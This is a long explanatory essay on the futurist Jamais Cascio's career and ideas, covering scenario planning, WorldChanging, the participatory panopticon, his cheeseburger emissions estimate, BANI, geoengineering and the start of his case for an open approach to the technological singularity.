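# Jamais Cascio: career, main works and views on technology and AI

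## Career: from scenario planning to WorldChanging and the Institute for the Future

Jamais Cascio is an American futurist who lives in the San Francisco Bay Area and writes about emerging technology, the environment and social change. He builds scenarios, which are plausible, internally consistent accounts of possible futures that organisations use to test their plans. He co-founded the environmental website WorldChanging in 2003. He also coined the term BANI (brittle, anxious, nonlinear, incomprehensible) to describe chaotic times, and many consultants have adopted it. For more than twenty years he has argued in public about how societies should handle powerful technologies, including artificial intelligence.

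Clients have hired Cascio as a generalist. The Institute for the Future, the Californian research group where he is a fellow, says he has produced scenarios and analysis for the 2020 World Expo, the state of California, the US Agency for International Development and a European carmaker, and that his work for the carmaker led to a significant change in its strategy. According to the author's blurb in AbeBooks' *Jamais Cascio*, he has lectured on deepfakes to the Arab Media Forum and on the politics of geoengineering to the US National Academies, and a nuclear policy organisation twice asked him for scenarios of global security. Both sources are promotional biographies, and the claim about the carmaker is hard to check because the Institute does not name the company.

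### Scenario planning and Global Business Network

In the 1990s, Cascio worked at Global Business Network (GBN), a consulting firm that helped pioneer scenario planning. This kind of planning starts from the view that nobody can predict the future of anything complicated, so a good plan has to hold up in several futures. Planners often choose two forces that matter a great deal and whose outcomes nobody knows. They draw each force as a line with opposite outcomes at its ends, which GBN called an "axis of uncertainty", and cross the two lines to make four boxes. They then write a story for each box and ask how their strategy would fare in it.

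In *Jamais Cascio*, a public conversation on the online forum the WELL (Lebkowsky and Cascio, 2013), host Jon Lebkowsky asked for an optimistic and a pessimistic picture of the next five years. Cascio combined two variables into four scenarios. Climate and economic disruption could come more slowly or faster than people fear, and the response could be wise, decisive action or more of the usual short-term goals. Slow disruption met by action gave a "wildly optimistic" scenario, and fast disruption met by neglect an especially pessimistic one. Slow disruption with neglect was roughly the status quo, and fast disruption met by action was the plausibly optimistic case. Cascio concluded that planners should concentrate on the response, since they cannot choose how quickly things get worse.

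Lebkowsky pointed out that the two lines are not independent, because decisive action would slow the disruption. Cascio's next post contained a partial answer. He wrote that climate effects trail emissions by decades, and that people in 2013 were living with carbon from the 1980s. The pace of climate change is therefore close to fixed over five years. This argument doesn't hold over fifty years, and it barely applies to the economic half of the line, since economies can respond to policy much sooner.

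Cascio thought that predicting a particular event for a particular date was "a mug's game", and that a forecaster looking five years ahead should look for the direction and force of change. A decade later, in *BANI and the Participatory Panopticon*, Cascio (2023) wrote that much of what futurists imagine will turn out entirely wrong, and that part of the goal is to be "usefully wrong". This is sensible, but it makes a futurist's record hard to judge, because four contrasting scenarios cover so many outcomes that events rarely refute them all. Two pieces of his work from the 2000s, a forecast about cameras and a calculation about cheeseburgers, are easier to test.

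Before he moved into foresight work, Cascio graduated from the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1988 in anthropology and history, then studied political science at Berkeley until 1993. At GBN he managed technology and information systems. The Wall Street Journal quoted him in that role in November 1996, saying that people were still trying to figure out how to make money on the Net. After several years at GBN, he went on to write scenarios himself, on energy for an industry think tank, on nuclear proliferation for a non-profit and on sustainable development for a group of clients.

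### WorldChanging

In October 2003 Cascio and the writer Alex Steffen launched WorldChanging, a non-profit website in San Francisco, with a small core of contributors. Its writers reported on tools, models and ideas that already worked, on the premise that the people developing them were scattered across fields and had not found one another. Much environmental journalism of the time instead warned of collapse unless industrial society scaled back. WorldChanging's outlook, which relies on innovation, design and social change to reach sustainability, became known as bright green.

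According to the Institute for the Future, Cascio wrote more of WorldChanging's content than any other contributor. His subjects included urban design, climate science, renewable energy, open-source models, social networks and "leapfrog" development, in which poorer countries skip a stage of technology, such as by adopting mobile phones without first laying telephone lines.

WorldChanging published a 600-page book in November 2006, with Steffen as editor and Cascio among more than sixty authors. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, in the New York Review of Books, found it refreshingly pragmatic but thought it relied slightly too much on individuals and too little on governments. Andrew Simms was harsher in New Scientist. He saw a technocratic mindset that brought in solutions from outside, when the people living with a problem, such as refugees, know perfectly well what they need. Cascio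 partly answers that complaint in his own writing on technology, where he calls for the affected public to take part in the decisions, but a catalogue of clever tools does not address it.

Cascio left WorldChanging early in 2006, a few months after the site had moved its offices to Seattle. The site had already won an Utne Independent Press Award for 2004, and Time named it among the fifteen best environmental websites in 2007. It relied on grants, book sales, speaking fees and donations, and in November 2010 it announced that it would close because it could not raise enough money. The charity Architecture for Humanity acquired it in 2011 and filed for bankruptcy in 2015. The site, which had originally published much of Cascio's early work, went offline around March 2016.

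### The participatory panopticon

Cascio first drew attention during his WorldChanging years with a forecast of what he called the participatory panopticon. He began writing about it in 2003 and presented it in a 2005 keynote at the MeshForum conference. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had used the word panopticon in the eighteenth century for a prison in which guards could watch every inmate at all times. In Cascio's version, ordinary people watch one another and the powerful.

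The participatory panopticon needs three technologies in one portable device: a good camera, a permanent network connection and cheap storage. People acquire such devices for ordinary reasons and record what interests them. Once enough of them can share their recordings instantly, almost anything anyone does may end up on record, often from several angles. No authority has to plan this, and Cascio's central argument was that it would emerge from many choices, each reasonable and even desirable. According to P2P Foundation's summary of the talk, *James Cascio on the Participatory Panopticon*, people lose their privacy, but those in power find it harder to lie, cheat and steal. He also imagined camera phones developing into "Personal Memory Assistants" that would keep anyone from forgetting anything, according to IEET's *Jamais on ITConversations* (2005).

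None of this was obvious in 2003, when camera phones took terrible pictures and uploading one could take minutes. Cascio has since given himself too much credit by writing that nobody else had put the pieces together for a public audience. David Brin, the scientist and novelist, had already argued in The Transparent Society (1998) that citizens should be able to turn cameras on officials. Cascio added the phone and an account of how the cameras would spread without anyone deciding that they should.

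By late 2006, Cascio could cite three cases in *New Column*: the comedian Michael Richards, caught on video in an outburst on stage; police at the University of California, Los Angeles, whom a bystander had filmed using force on a student; and Senator George Allen of Virginia, whose recorded insult hurt him politically. In earlier years, he argued, each episode would have survived for a while as a rumour. He predicted that several phones would capture the next newsworthy event, and that somebody would fake a video to damage a candidate before the 2008 US election. He also expected police officers to start wearing cameras in self-defence, and to be less inclined to behave carelessly or corruptly because they knew every encounter was on record.

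The forecast about police has held up best, though only in part. Citizens' recordings made it much harder for institutions to treat police violence as a rare exception. Police forces did adopt body cameras, which Cascio later described as a direct counter to the public's phones, but the accountability he hoped for has lagged behind their adoption. He wrote in 2023 that officers can switch the cameras off, that many agencies keep the footage private, and that attempts to change the law had largely failed, although public norms about the use of force had shifted considerably. He had anticipated the problem in his 2006 column, where he expected the deterrent to be stronger if the public could see recordings soon after officers made them.

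Cascio openly acknowledges that he expected people to record continuously and underestimated how intrusive that would feel. He also expected wearable devices, which in 2023 he still thought were a few years away. Both were large parts of his original forecast. Treder (2009), in *Participatory Panopticon's Bumpy Road*, described a world in which people could replay almost everything they had seen and said, and quoted Cascio as expecting it "probably within the next decade, certainly within the next two". Instead, people record selectively, raising a phone when something happens. Velcro City's *Past futures / participatory panopticon revisited*, a later retrospective by another futures writer, similarly concluded that a fair bit of the forecast had come about in a somewhat different form.

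The harm also fell more widely than the early version suggested. Cascio had warned in the 2006 column that the cameras would watch everyone, but most of his examples were officials and celebrities. One reader objected that citizens might use the same tools to take part in their own oppression. By 2023 Cascio was describing online swarms in which tens or hundreds of thousands of people attack a stranger, sometimes the wrong one. He offered no remedy, because each of the technologies involved is too useful to give up.

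### Open the Future and the cheeseburger

In March 2006 Cascio opened his own site, Open the Future, named after an essay he had written in 2004. That year he described the futurists he admired as "society's radar", giving early warning of big changes. The site's most widely circulated piece was an estimate of the greenhouse gas emissions from a single cheeseburger. It appeared in dozens of newspapers and magazines and in a museum exhibit, at a time when few people had a sense of what a carbon footprint was.

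He began with a Swedish study that estimated that producing one burger takes about 7 to 20 megajoules (MJ) of energy, from growing the cattle feed to pickling the cucumbers. Climate Change Blog's *The Footprint of a Cheeseburger* (2007) preserves the core of his first version. He assigned 4.7 to 10.8 MJ to diesel, for farming and transport, and 2.6 to 8.4 MJ to electricity, for processing, storage and cooking. He multiplied these figures by the carbon in each fuel and got 127 to 426 grams of carbon, which he rounded up to between a quarter and half a kilogram to allow for running the restaurant and driving to it.

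That was far too low. Later in January, Fat Knowledge's *The Carbon Footprint of a Cheeseburger* (2007) reported a failed attempt to reproduce the figures. Cascio found the reason and posted it in the comments. He had used the weight of the carbon in the fuel, while the post used the weight of the carbon dioxide it forms when it burns, which is about 3.7 times as much. "Yours is the correct value," he wrote. This error explains the diesel figures but only part of the gap in the electricity figures, where the corrected numbers are ten or eleven times the originals. That leaves a factor of about three. He had probably counted the carbon in 2.6 to 8.4 MJ worth of gas or coal, but a power station has to burn roughly three times that much fuel to deliver the same energy as electricity.

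Sindicich, in *You will never eat a cheeseburger again after reading this*, retold the finished calculation, whose fuel figures match the blogger's to the gram. Diesel contributes 350 to 800 grams of CO2 and electricity 416 to 2,200, depending on the burger and on whether the power station burns gas or coal. Together that is about 0.8 to 3 kg. Then comes the cow. Cascio assumed that it lives for two years, gives off 110 kg of methane a year, and yields 500 pounds of meat, enough for 2,000 quarter-pound burgers. He counted each kilogram of methane as 23 kg of CO2. So:

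2 × 110 × 23 ÷ 2,000 = 2.53 kg of CO2 equivalent per burger.

Cascio used 2.6 kg. Adding that to the fuel figure gives 3.4 to 5.6 kg, slightly below the 3.6 to 6.1 kg in the Institute for the Future's *Cheezborger, cheezborger, cheezborger*. An allowance for the restaurant and the drive, like the one in his first version, would account for the difference.

To scale up, he took 300 million Americans eating either one or three burgers a week, rounded to 50 or 150 a year, and used 4.35 kg per burger, a little under the middle of his range. He converted the total into sport utility vehicles (SUVs) at 10 tonnes of CO2 a year each, the figure for a Hummer H3. Running his full range through the same steps gives a wider spread than the one he published:

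| Burgers per person per week | At 3.6 kg each | At 4.35 kg (Cascio's figure) | At 6.1 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 54 million tonnes; 5.4 million SUVs | 65 million tonnes; 6.5 million SUVs | 92 million tonnes; 9.2 million SUVs |
| Three | 162 million tonnes; 16.2 million SUVs | 196 million tonnes; 19.6 million SUVs | 275 million tonnes; 27.5 million SUVs |

The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison that made it famous is less reliable. Sustainable Transition's *Food for Thought* (2009) quoted Cascio comparing his burger equivalent of 6.5 to 19.6 million SUVs with the roughly 16 million on American roads, which suggests that burgers might do as much damage as the whole fleet. Figures from the State of Hawaii put the national fleet at 15.5 million in 1997 and 24.2 million in 2002, so his count was years out of date. Against the 2002 fleet, his burgers match between a quarter and four-fifths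 of the SUVs. His figure of 10 tonnes per vehicle has the opposite effect. It implies that each SUV burns more than 1,100 gallons of petrol a year, and a lower figure would raise the number of SUVs that the burgers equal.

The biggest unknown is how many burgers Americans eat, and a later version of the calculation used a figure between Cascio's two cases. KQED's *Cheeseburger, cheeseburger, cheeseburger* reported 100 a year and a national total of 150 million tonnes, or 5 kg per burger. Retellings also became less cautious. Sustainable Transition called the total for three burgers a week conservative, although it was the higher of Cascio's two cases.

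The finding about the cow is more robust than the one about cars. Methane makes up more than half of the 4.35 kg, so cleaner electricity and transport would leave most of the footprint in place. Fat Knowledge calculated that 150 burgers a year, at 4 kg each, came to a little under 3 per cent of an average American's emissions, which sounds much smaller than the comparison with millions of SUVs but describes the same quantity.

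### Institutes and recognition

In these years Cascio also joined groups that study future technologies. He was Director of Impacts Analysis at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied how molecular-scale manufacturing might affect society. He became a Senior Fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded and chaired.

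His longest association is with the Institute for the Future, a non-profit in Palo Alto that studies long-term change for companies, governments and foundations. He has written dozens of scenarios there and was a main contributor to its annual Ten-Year Forecast. The Institute now dates his appointment as Distinguished Fellow to 2010, but he worked there earlier. The Institute's *Politics* (2007) made the participatory panopticon part of that year's forecast, and the Institute promoted it with a conversation between Brin and "IFTF's own Jamais Cascio". The 2010 title is also doubtful. According to an older biography, the Institute's *Jamais Cascio*, he became a Research Fellow that year, and LAUNCH (2012) still called him that in October 2012. He most likely took up a fellowship in 2010 and received the higher title some years later.

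In November 2009 the magazine Foreign Policy ranked him 72nd on its first list of 100 Top Global Thinkers, "for being our moral guide to the future". He was placed between Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who expects machines to match people by 2045, and Bostrom. *List of “Top 100 Global Thinkers” includes two from IEET* (Cascio, 2009) reproduced the entry. The editors praised his new book on geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, for showing how such intervention would put enormous power in a few hands. They also cited his calls to decentralise the financial system and to make resilience, rather than sustainability, the goal of environmentalism. They called him a leading thinker on robot ethics too, but named none of his work on the subject. In 2017 the University of Advancing Technology, a private college in Arizona, gave him an honorary doctorate.

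## Books, games and scenarios: from Transhuman Space to BANI

### Role-playing in the year 2100

Cascio's first two books were supplements to David Pulver's role-playing game Transhuman Space (2002). The game is set across the solar system in 2100, when people can copy their minds into computers, some animals have enhanced intelligence and some software is self-aware. In *Designer's Notes*, Cascio recalled feeling déjà vu when he first heard of it, because he was already running his own, darker game based on trends he had met in his work. He thought Pulver's future was more optimistic than many futurists would allow. Its climate was bad but not ruinous, and its intelligent machines mostly helped people without replacing them.

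Cascio's *Transhuman Space: Broken Dreams* (2003) covers the people who gain little from all this. Poor countries fall further behind, companies and armies fight over markets and ideas, and governments run police-state software. A passage he cut for length shows how he worked. In it, he answers a mundane question, how people get online in 2100, with a price list. Most governments provide free access with almost no security. A $100 monthly subscription makes the user harder to hack, and a $200 one hides nearly all advertising.

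Privacy in the game has become something people buy, although nobody planned it that way, and the rules quantify the difference between the two services. A player rolls three dice and succeeds if the total is no higher than the character's skill, so a hacker with a skill of 10 normally succeeds half the time. Against someone on the free service, the rules add 2 to that skill, which raises the chance of success to about 74 per cent. Against the $100 subscriber, they subtract 2, which lowers it to about 26 per cent.

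Cascio's *Transhuman Space: Toxic Memes* (2004) depicts a future in which memetics, the analysis and engineering of ideas, is a mature science. Its practitioners can shape beliefs for money, power, religion or fun, and the book includes more than a hundred cults, conspiracies and fringe movements for players to meet. Memetics never became a science, and its main academic journal closed in 2005. The book's underlying concern, that people might no longer know which of their beliefs are their own, has stayed more relevant, and Cascio returned to it when he wrote about misinformation two decades later.

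William Stoddard, who ran two campaigns in the setting, praised it in Black Gate's *A High-Tech Sandbox* for conflicts that arise from its own logic. The main example is a war over whether information should be free to copy. A harsher reader objected in *on transhuman space* (2019) that countries that were rich in 2000 are still ahead in 2100, that the setting equates better technology with a better society, and that the bloc that rejects intellectual property is always the villain. Cascio inherited those premises from Pulver. *Broken Dreams* is devoted to the setting's losers, but it still describes them as behind.

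### The Metaverse Roadmap and its two axes

In 2007 Cascio, the futurist John Smart and the virtual-worlds developer Jerry Paffendorf published the Metaverse Roadmap, a study of how the web might become three-dimensional over the following ten years. They sorted the possibilities with two axes. One runs from augmentation, technology that adds information or controls to the physical world, to simulation, technology that models the world or creates a new one. The other runs from intimate technology, which concerns the user's own identity and actions, to external technology, which concerns the user's surroundings. Crossing them gives four worlds:

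| | Augmentation | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Intimate** | Lifelogging: people record their own lives with devices they carry | Virtual worlds: people act through an avatar in an invented place, as in Second Life |
| **External** | Augmented reality: people see information laid over their surroundings | Mirror worlds: people explore a digital model of the real world, as in Google Earth |

This resembles the method Cascio had learned at Global Business Network, where the two ends of an axis are rival outcomes, such as slow and fast disruption. But here the ends are kinds of technology, and all four worlds can arrive together. A phone with a map, a step counter, a camera filter and an online game has elements of all four. The Metaverse Roadmap predicted that the worlds would blend.

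The diagram is still useful as a classification, and Cascio soon reused it to discuss the singularity. It is less useful for testing a plan, because it sets out the options but gives no reason to expect one to become popular before another. Digital maps and online games attracted enormous numbers of users, but total lifelogging never did, and neither did the continuous recording in his forecast about cameras. Meta, which renamed itself after the metaverse in 2021, has lost tens of billions of dollars on headsets and virtual worlds.

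### Superstruct

The Institute for the Future used a game called Superstruct to ask people what they would do in a future crisis. Superstruct ran for six weeks from October 2008. The game designer Jane McGonigal managed play, and Cascio wrote the scenarios. About 5,000 players each imagined their own life in 2019, when a fictional forecasting system had warned that humanity might have only 23 years left.

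The game set out five threats: pandemic disease, a failing food system, a struggle over energy, attacks on networks people depended on, and mass displacement. Players used blogs, videos and forums to describe how they were coping, then proposed "superstructures", collaborations that joined existing groups to deal with a threat. For example, a player might link hospitals with neighbourhood organisations. McGonigal and Cascio wanted to see what ordinary people would invent once they accepted the premise, and no one won by predicting correctly.

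The pandemic scenario became famous in 2020. Its fictional disease, Respiratory Distress Syndrome or ReDS, spreads in 2019, the year the real coronavirus appeared. In Soonish (2020), a podcast about the future, the host Wade Roush called the exercise "frighteningly accurate". The date impressed him most, but it deserves the least credit, because all five threats were set in 2019 to fit the Institute's yearly forecasts, which look about ten years ahead.

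The details of ReDS match COVID-19 only loosely. ReDS hit tropical and subtropical cities hardest and was already a familiar, recurring disease, whereas COVID-19 was new and struck northern Italy, Madrid and New York early. The fictional outbreaks, which people simply live with, fit the world of 2023 better than that of 2020. Cascio classed a pandemic as a wild card, an event that planners know will come but cannot date.

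McGonigal defends such games by arguing that they prepare players' minds, so that people adapt faster when the unthinkable happens. That is plausible, but showing it would require comparing players with similar people who had not played. Superstruct did not prepare governments. Roush pointed out that hospitals had too few spare beds and masks in 2020, and that the White House had closed its global health security directorate in 2018. Experts had recommended such precautions for years, and the game's players had no power to order them.

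### Hacking the Earth

Hacking the Earth, Cascio's self-published 2009 book, collects essays on geoengineering that he had been writing since 2005. He argued that geoengineering doesn't address the causes of warming, but that governments may turn to it anyway as the damage mounts. He wanted researchers to study its side effects and politics before anyone is desperate enough to use it.

The best-known proposal imitates a volcanic eruption. Aircraft would release sulphur compounds into the stratosphere, forming particles that reflect a little sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet this way by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. The method is fast and looks cheap compared with replacing the world's energy system. But carbon dioxide would continue to accumulate and acidify the oceans, and if the flights stopped suddenly, the warming they had masked would return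 within a decade or two. Rainfall would also shift, helping some countries and hurting others, so someone would have to decide which countries to favour. Cascio warned in Foreign Policy in 2008 that states might even use such techniques as weapons.

Opponents reply that research itself is dangerous, because the prospect of a cheap fix weakens the will to cut emissions. This was one reason the political scientist Frank Biermann and dozens of colleagues called in 2022 for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. Cascio accepted that solar geoengineering could never replace emission cuts, but argued that a government facing failed harvests would try it even if no one knew which versions were most harmful.

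Experiments on individuals give the opponents little support. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) let German participants spend money on offsetting their emissions, and those who had first been told about stratospheric particles offset more than those who had not. But the opponents worry mainly about governments and oil companies, which have far more to gain from delay, and an experiment with private citizens cannot settle how they would behave.

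Research has continued haltingly. Harvard scientists abandoned a small balloon experiment in 2024 after years of opposition, including from the Sámi people of northern Sweden, where they had planned a test flight. Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that includes small outdoor experiments, and Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million. The field entered 2026 with more money than ever but still no international rules for deployment. Cascio had helped write a drama about a similar situation, Bluebird AR, which Australia's national broadcaster ran in 2010. It let its audience piece together the story of a billionaire's secret geoengineering project.

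### BANI

BANI, the idea for which Cascio is now best known, began as a complaint about another acronym. In the late 1980s the US Army War College developed VUCA (volatile, uncertain, complex, ambiguous) to describe the world that officers would face after the Cold War. Business consultants adopted it, especially after the attacks of September 2001, and by the late 2010s Cascio's clients were asking him to put it in his presentations. He objected that if every situation is volatile and uncertain, the words no longer pick out the unusual ones. Roush compared VUCA to a thermometer that stops at boiling point when everything is boiling.

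Cascio presented BANI, his replacement for the VUCA framework, at the Institute for the Future in late 2018, but it drew little interest. He published an essay on it on Medium in April 2020, after a friend urged him to, and within weeks the essay was getting thousands of readers a day. In *A Taxonomy of Chaos* (2023), Cascio explained each term with an example.

**Brittle** systems look strong until they suddenly break. His example is guano, the bird and bat droppings that nineteenth-century farmers prized as fertiliser and countries fought over. He wrote that guano lost its value within a few years when the Haber-Bosch process made artificial fertiliser possible. This is wrong, because chemists first demonstrated the process in 1909, decades after Peru had dug out its best deposits and farmers had begun switching to Chilean nitrates. The Peruvian state's finances, which depended on guano,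 did break, and it defaulted on its foreign debt in 1876. A better and more recent example, which he gave on the Curious Advantage podcast, is the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024. It disabled about eight million machines and, with them, airlines and health services that had no way to reverse it.

**Anxious** systems give people choices with no good answer and make trust difficult. He points to malinformation, which for him includes deliberate falsehoods, errors and confusion. He argues that it is usually meant to make people doubt something true, and that it often does so without making them believe anything false. He added "anxious" after reading posts by young people who were frightened about their futures.

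**Nonlinear** means that causes and effects do not match in size or speed. Cascio's main example is the delay between emitting greenhouse gases and feeling the heat, which he puts at ten to thirty years. The delay matters politically because voters who give up flying will see no benefit for a long time. But this example shows a delay rather than a disproportion, since global warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. The spread of a virus, which he also mentions, fits the term much better, because a few early cases can make the difference between a cluster and an epidemic.

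**Incomprehensible** events have causes that people cannot trace or understand. Cascio cites machine-learning systems whose makers struggle to explain the systems' decisions, such as a self-driving car that kept mistaking the moon for a traffic signal. This term drew the most resistance. In Serious Insights, a friend and colleague of his replied that he does not find the future incomprehensible, and that new acronyms confuse the people futurists should be helping.

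#### Who took it up

In *From VUCA to BANI* (Sirius, 2025), Cascio told the writer R. U. Sirius that the first people to embrace BANI were mostly in the Global South, beginning with Brazil and then South Asia. He explained that places overwhelmed by events prefer BANI, while VUCA survives where institutions still mostly work. Cascio bases this on the links and invitations he sees, so it may partly reflect who contacts him. Other sources also suggest that BANI is widely used. *Facing the BANI World* (2021), a journal editorial, adopted the term within sixteen months of his essay, and Pandya (2024), in *Brittle, Anxious, Nonlinear, and Incomprehensible*, told readers of Fortune that it had replaced VUCA. In *It is time we leave VUCA world behind*, South Africa's UCT Graduate School of Business credited BANI to a German consultant, Stephan Grabmeier, rather than Cascio.

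In 2023 Cascio insisted that BANI was only a description and would not give anyone a leadership strategy. Cascio, Johansen and Williams (2025), in *Navigating the Age of Chaos*, went further and offered leaders a set of responses. Bob Johansen, a former president of the Institute for the Future, had already written a positive counterpart to VUCA, and Angela F. Williams runs the charity United Way Worldwide. Their "Positive BANI" answers each term in turn:

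- Bendable, for brittle: keep reserves and backup plans.
- Attentive, for anxious: notice distress in oneself and others, and build trust.
- Neuroflexible, for nonlinear: improvise, experiment and adjust.
- Interconnected, for incomprehensible: consult people who see the problem differently.

Brittleness has the clearest mechanism. Cascio blames much of it on efficiency, since an organisation that removes every spare part and spare hour has nothing in reserve when something fails. Keeping some slack costs money in ordinary years, but it helps in bad ones and can protect against dangers that nobody planned for. Cascio says that many Californian organisations adapted quickly to COVID-19 because they had prepared for an earthquake that would keep staff from reaching the office.

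The other pairings are looser, and Cascio admits that he and Johansen "shoehorned" the responses into the acronym. In 2020 he had proposed intuition and empathy as the response to the incomprehensible. The fourth response was later going to be "inclusive", but it was dropped after objections in a changed political climate.

#### Does it describe anything?

Ben Gilad, who trains companies to analyse their competitors, thinks BANI is a label for consultants to sell. In Octopus Intelligence's *Are we Doing Competitive Intelligence or VUCA or BANI?* he argued that the world is surely no more BANI than it used to be, and that people who find it incomprehensible have not tried hard enough to see it from other points of view. The outbreak of war in 1914 and the stock market crash of 1929 may support his first claim.

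In *Understanding and responding to a chaotic world* (January 2026), Cascio wrote that BANI is "not saying something about the world" but about how people perceive it. If so, BANI, like the word "bewildering", cannot fail for lack of predictions. But he has not held to this consistently. In 2020 he had told Roush that BANI felt right because "it was saying something about the world". The 2026 essay also makes claims about the world, defining brittle systems as ones that can fail abruptly and stating that a BANI world cannot return to a simpler time. When Vladimir Mokiy, a scholar of transdisciplinary research, asked him in the comments to define "world" and "chaos" and to say whether it was all in his head, Cascio replied that he believed it was not. He also conceded that BANI "emerged from a visceral sense of chaos, not a solemn research program".

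The evidence for his claim about perception is mixed. In Gallup's worldwide surveys, reports of worry, stress, sadness, anger and pain rose by about a third between the mid-2000s and 2021. This supports him, although the rise began well before the break in patterns that he dates to about 2018. He also said, incorrectly, on Curious Advantage that suicide rates are up all over the world. The World Health Organization found that the global rate fell by 36 per cent between 2000 and 2019, although it rose in the Americas.

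Scholars have so far mostly used BANI without testing it, and the older acronym, VUCA, has a similar history. When VUCA was more than thirty years old, Taskan, Junça-Silva and Caetano reviewed the research on it and found too few empirical studies to judge how using it had affected businesses. The management scholars Nathan Bennett and James Lemoine had criticized its use more sharply in 2014, arguing that leaders who treat VUCA as a single problem conclude that they can do nothing about it, when each of its four conditions calls for a different remedy, such as spare capacity for volatility and better information for uncertainty.

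This applies to BANI when someone calls the whole world brittle, anxious, nonlinear and incomprehensible, as its admirers usually do, but less so when someone asks which of the four words describes a particular hospital or supply chain. Used that way, BANI is a decent checklist for finding weak points. It can't be used to predict which strong-looking system will break, and Cascio has never produced evidence that more of them are breaking now than in earlier decades.

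### Foresight forensics

For about ten years Cascio has also been comparing his old forecasts with events once the dates they describe have arrived, a practice he calls foresight forensics. He told Sirius that he had been largely accurate about the effects of technologies such as self-driving cars, biotechnology, and networks and cameras everywhere. The forecasts that depended on people changing their behaviour to improve the world were "terribly, hilariously wrong" in nearly every case. He said that some people do change, but rarely enough of them to matter, and that when behaviour does improve the world, the improvement is usually a side effect of something people wanted for other reasons.

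Cascio made this assessment himself, choosing the forecasts and deciding what counted as a hit. "Largely on target" is a generous standard for predictions about the kinds of effects a technology has, because it ignores timing. Self-driving cars, for example, took far longer to arrive than most people expected in the early 2010s. Researchers who score forecasters, such as the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ask for a probability and a deadline in advance so that nobody can adjust the target later. Cascio declines on principle to attach odds to his scenarios. He has told Lebkowsky, and his own audiences over the years, that a scenario exists to make people ask how they would respond.

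The finding is still believable, partly because it is unflattering. It also fits what happened with the participatory panopticon, as cameras spread much faster than the police accountability Cascio had hoped for.

It has awkward implications for the rest of his work. If people seldom change to improve the future, governments will probably resort to geoengineering, as he predicted in 2009, but they are also more likely to let it replace emission cuts, as his opponents fear. Three of the four responses in Positive BANI also require people to become more attentive, flexible and open to others, and he concluded in his own review that he had been wrong to expect that kind of change.

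## The case for an open singularity

Cascio's longest-running argument about AI concerns the singularity, a hypothesised period in which greater-than-human machine intelligence changes the world beyond prediction. His argument depends on large numbers of people acting together to improve the future, a kind of change he later found he had been wrong to expect. The idea of the singularity comes mostly from the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create such intelligence soon and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. By 2000, two well-known American technologists, Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, took the prospect seriously but drew opposite lessons from it, and Cascio disagreed with both.

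### Kurzweil's promise and Joy's warning

Kurzweil (2006) describes the singularity as a period of technological change so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human life, as people combine their brain power with that of machines. According to *Three AI Futures* in Communications of the ACM, he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, conversing so well that people take it for human, and that the singularity would arrive by 2045.

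People picture progress as a straight line, Kurzweil (2000) argued in *Promise and Peril*, when it actually compounds. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. The figure follows if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

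The last decade supplies half of that total, so almost everything depends on whether the doubling continues. Thorstad (2024) objected to a similar assumption in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that philosophers who expect self-improving AI to quickly become vastly more intelligent than people have not justified the growth they assume. AI's progress since 2000 doesn't settle that dispute, but it has been much closer to what Kurzweil expected than to what most of his early critics expected.

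Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was alarmed that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and explode only once, but Joy (2000) wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* that an engineered virus or a self-copying machine might require only knowledge and could multiply. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Later that year he compared it to giving everyone on a plane a button that could crash it, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Our changing face* (2000) reported.

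Joy rejected the idea of building defences. A protective swarm of tiny machines, for example, might malfunction and attack the living things it was supposed to protect, as an immune system can attack its own body. He also thought defences would come too late. He instead proposed "relinquishment", in which humanity would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop seeking certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to the international convention of 1972. Inspectors would have to check companies as well as government laboratories, and scientists would have to report violations even if it ended their careers. Joy's plan therefore also needed a good deal of openness, but towards inspectors rather than the public.

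Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers but thought a ban on whole fields would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. He preferred narrow restrictions, such as forbidding machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment and requiring any self-copying machine to get its instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. The history of computer viruses reassured him because an "immune system" of defences had developed in response, and he estimated that viruses did less than a thousandth as much damage as computers did good.

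Kurzweil was optimistic about technology, but he wanted to keep at least one piece of knowledge secret. In October 2005, after scientists published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, he and Joy wrote in the New York Times that releasing it was a serious mistake. In *Secrecy vs. openness*, McCullagh (2005) circulated a rebuttal from Jon Dugan at Stanford, who accepted their account of the threat but not their conclusion.

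### Cascio's argument for openness

Cascio debated Joy in April 2000, the month the article appeared. By Cascio's account, Joy called for a top-down international regime modelled on the control of nuclear weapons, and Cascio proposed openness instead. He developed this idea in an essay that gave his later website its name. The published copy is dated 19 February 2004, but its main example comes from early 2003. He seems to have written it in 2003 for the last issue of the magazine Whole Earth, which ran out of money before printing it.

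In *Open the Future*, Cascio (2004) argues that enthusiasts and opponents of the singularity make the same mistake of treating the future as something that simply happens. The enthusiasts say that nobody can stop the singularity, and the opponents describe people as its victims. He thought that people could choose, and that they would choose better if they could see what was going on. His case has five steps, and some are much stronger than others.

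He began by claiming that bans drive dangerous work into secrecy. The strongest evidence for this is the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that Joy admired. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. But the treaty may also have kept many other countries from starting programmes, and nobody suggests that the world would have been safer if the Soviet laboratories had published their results.

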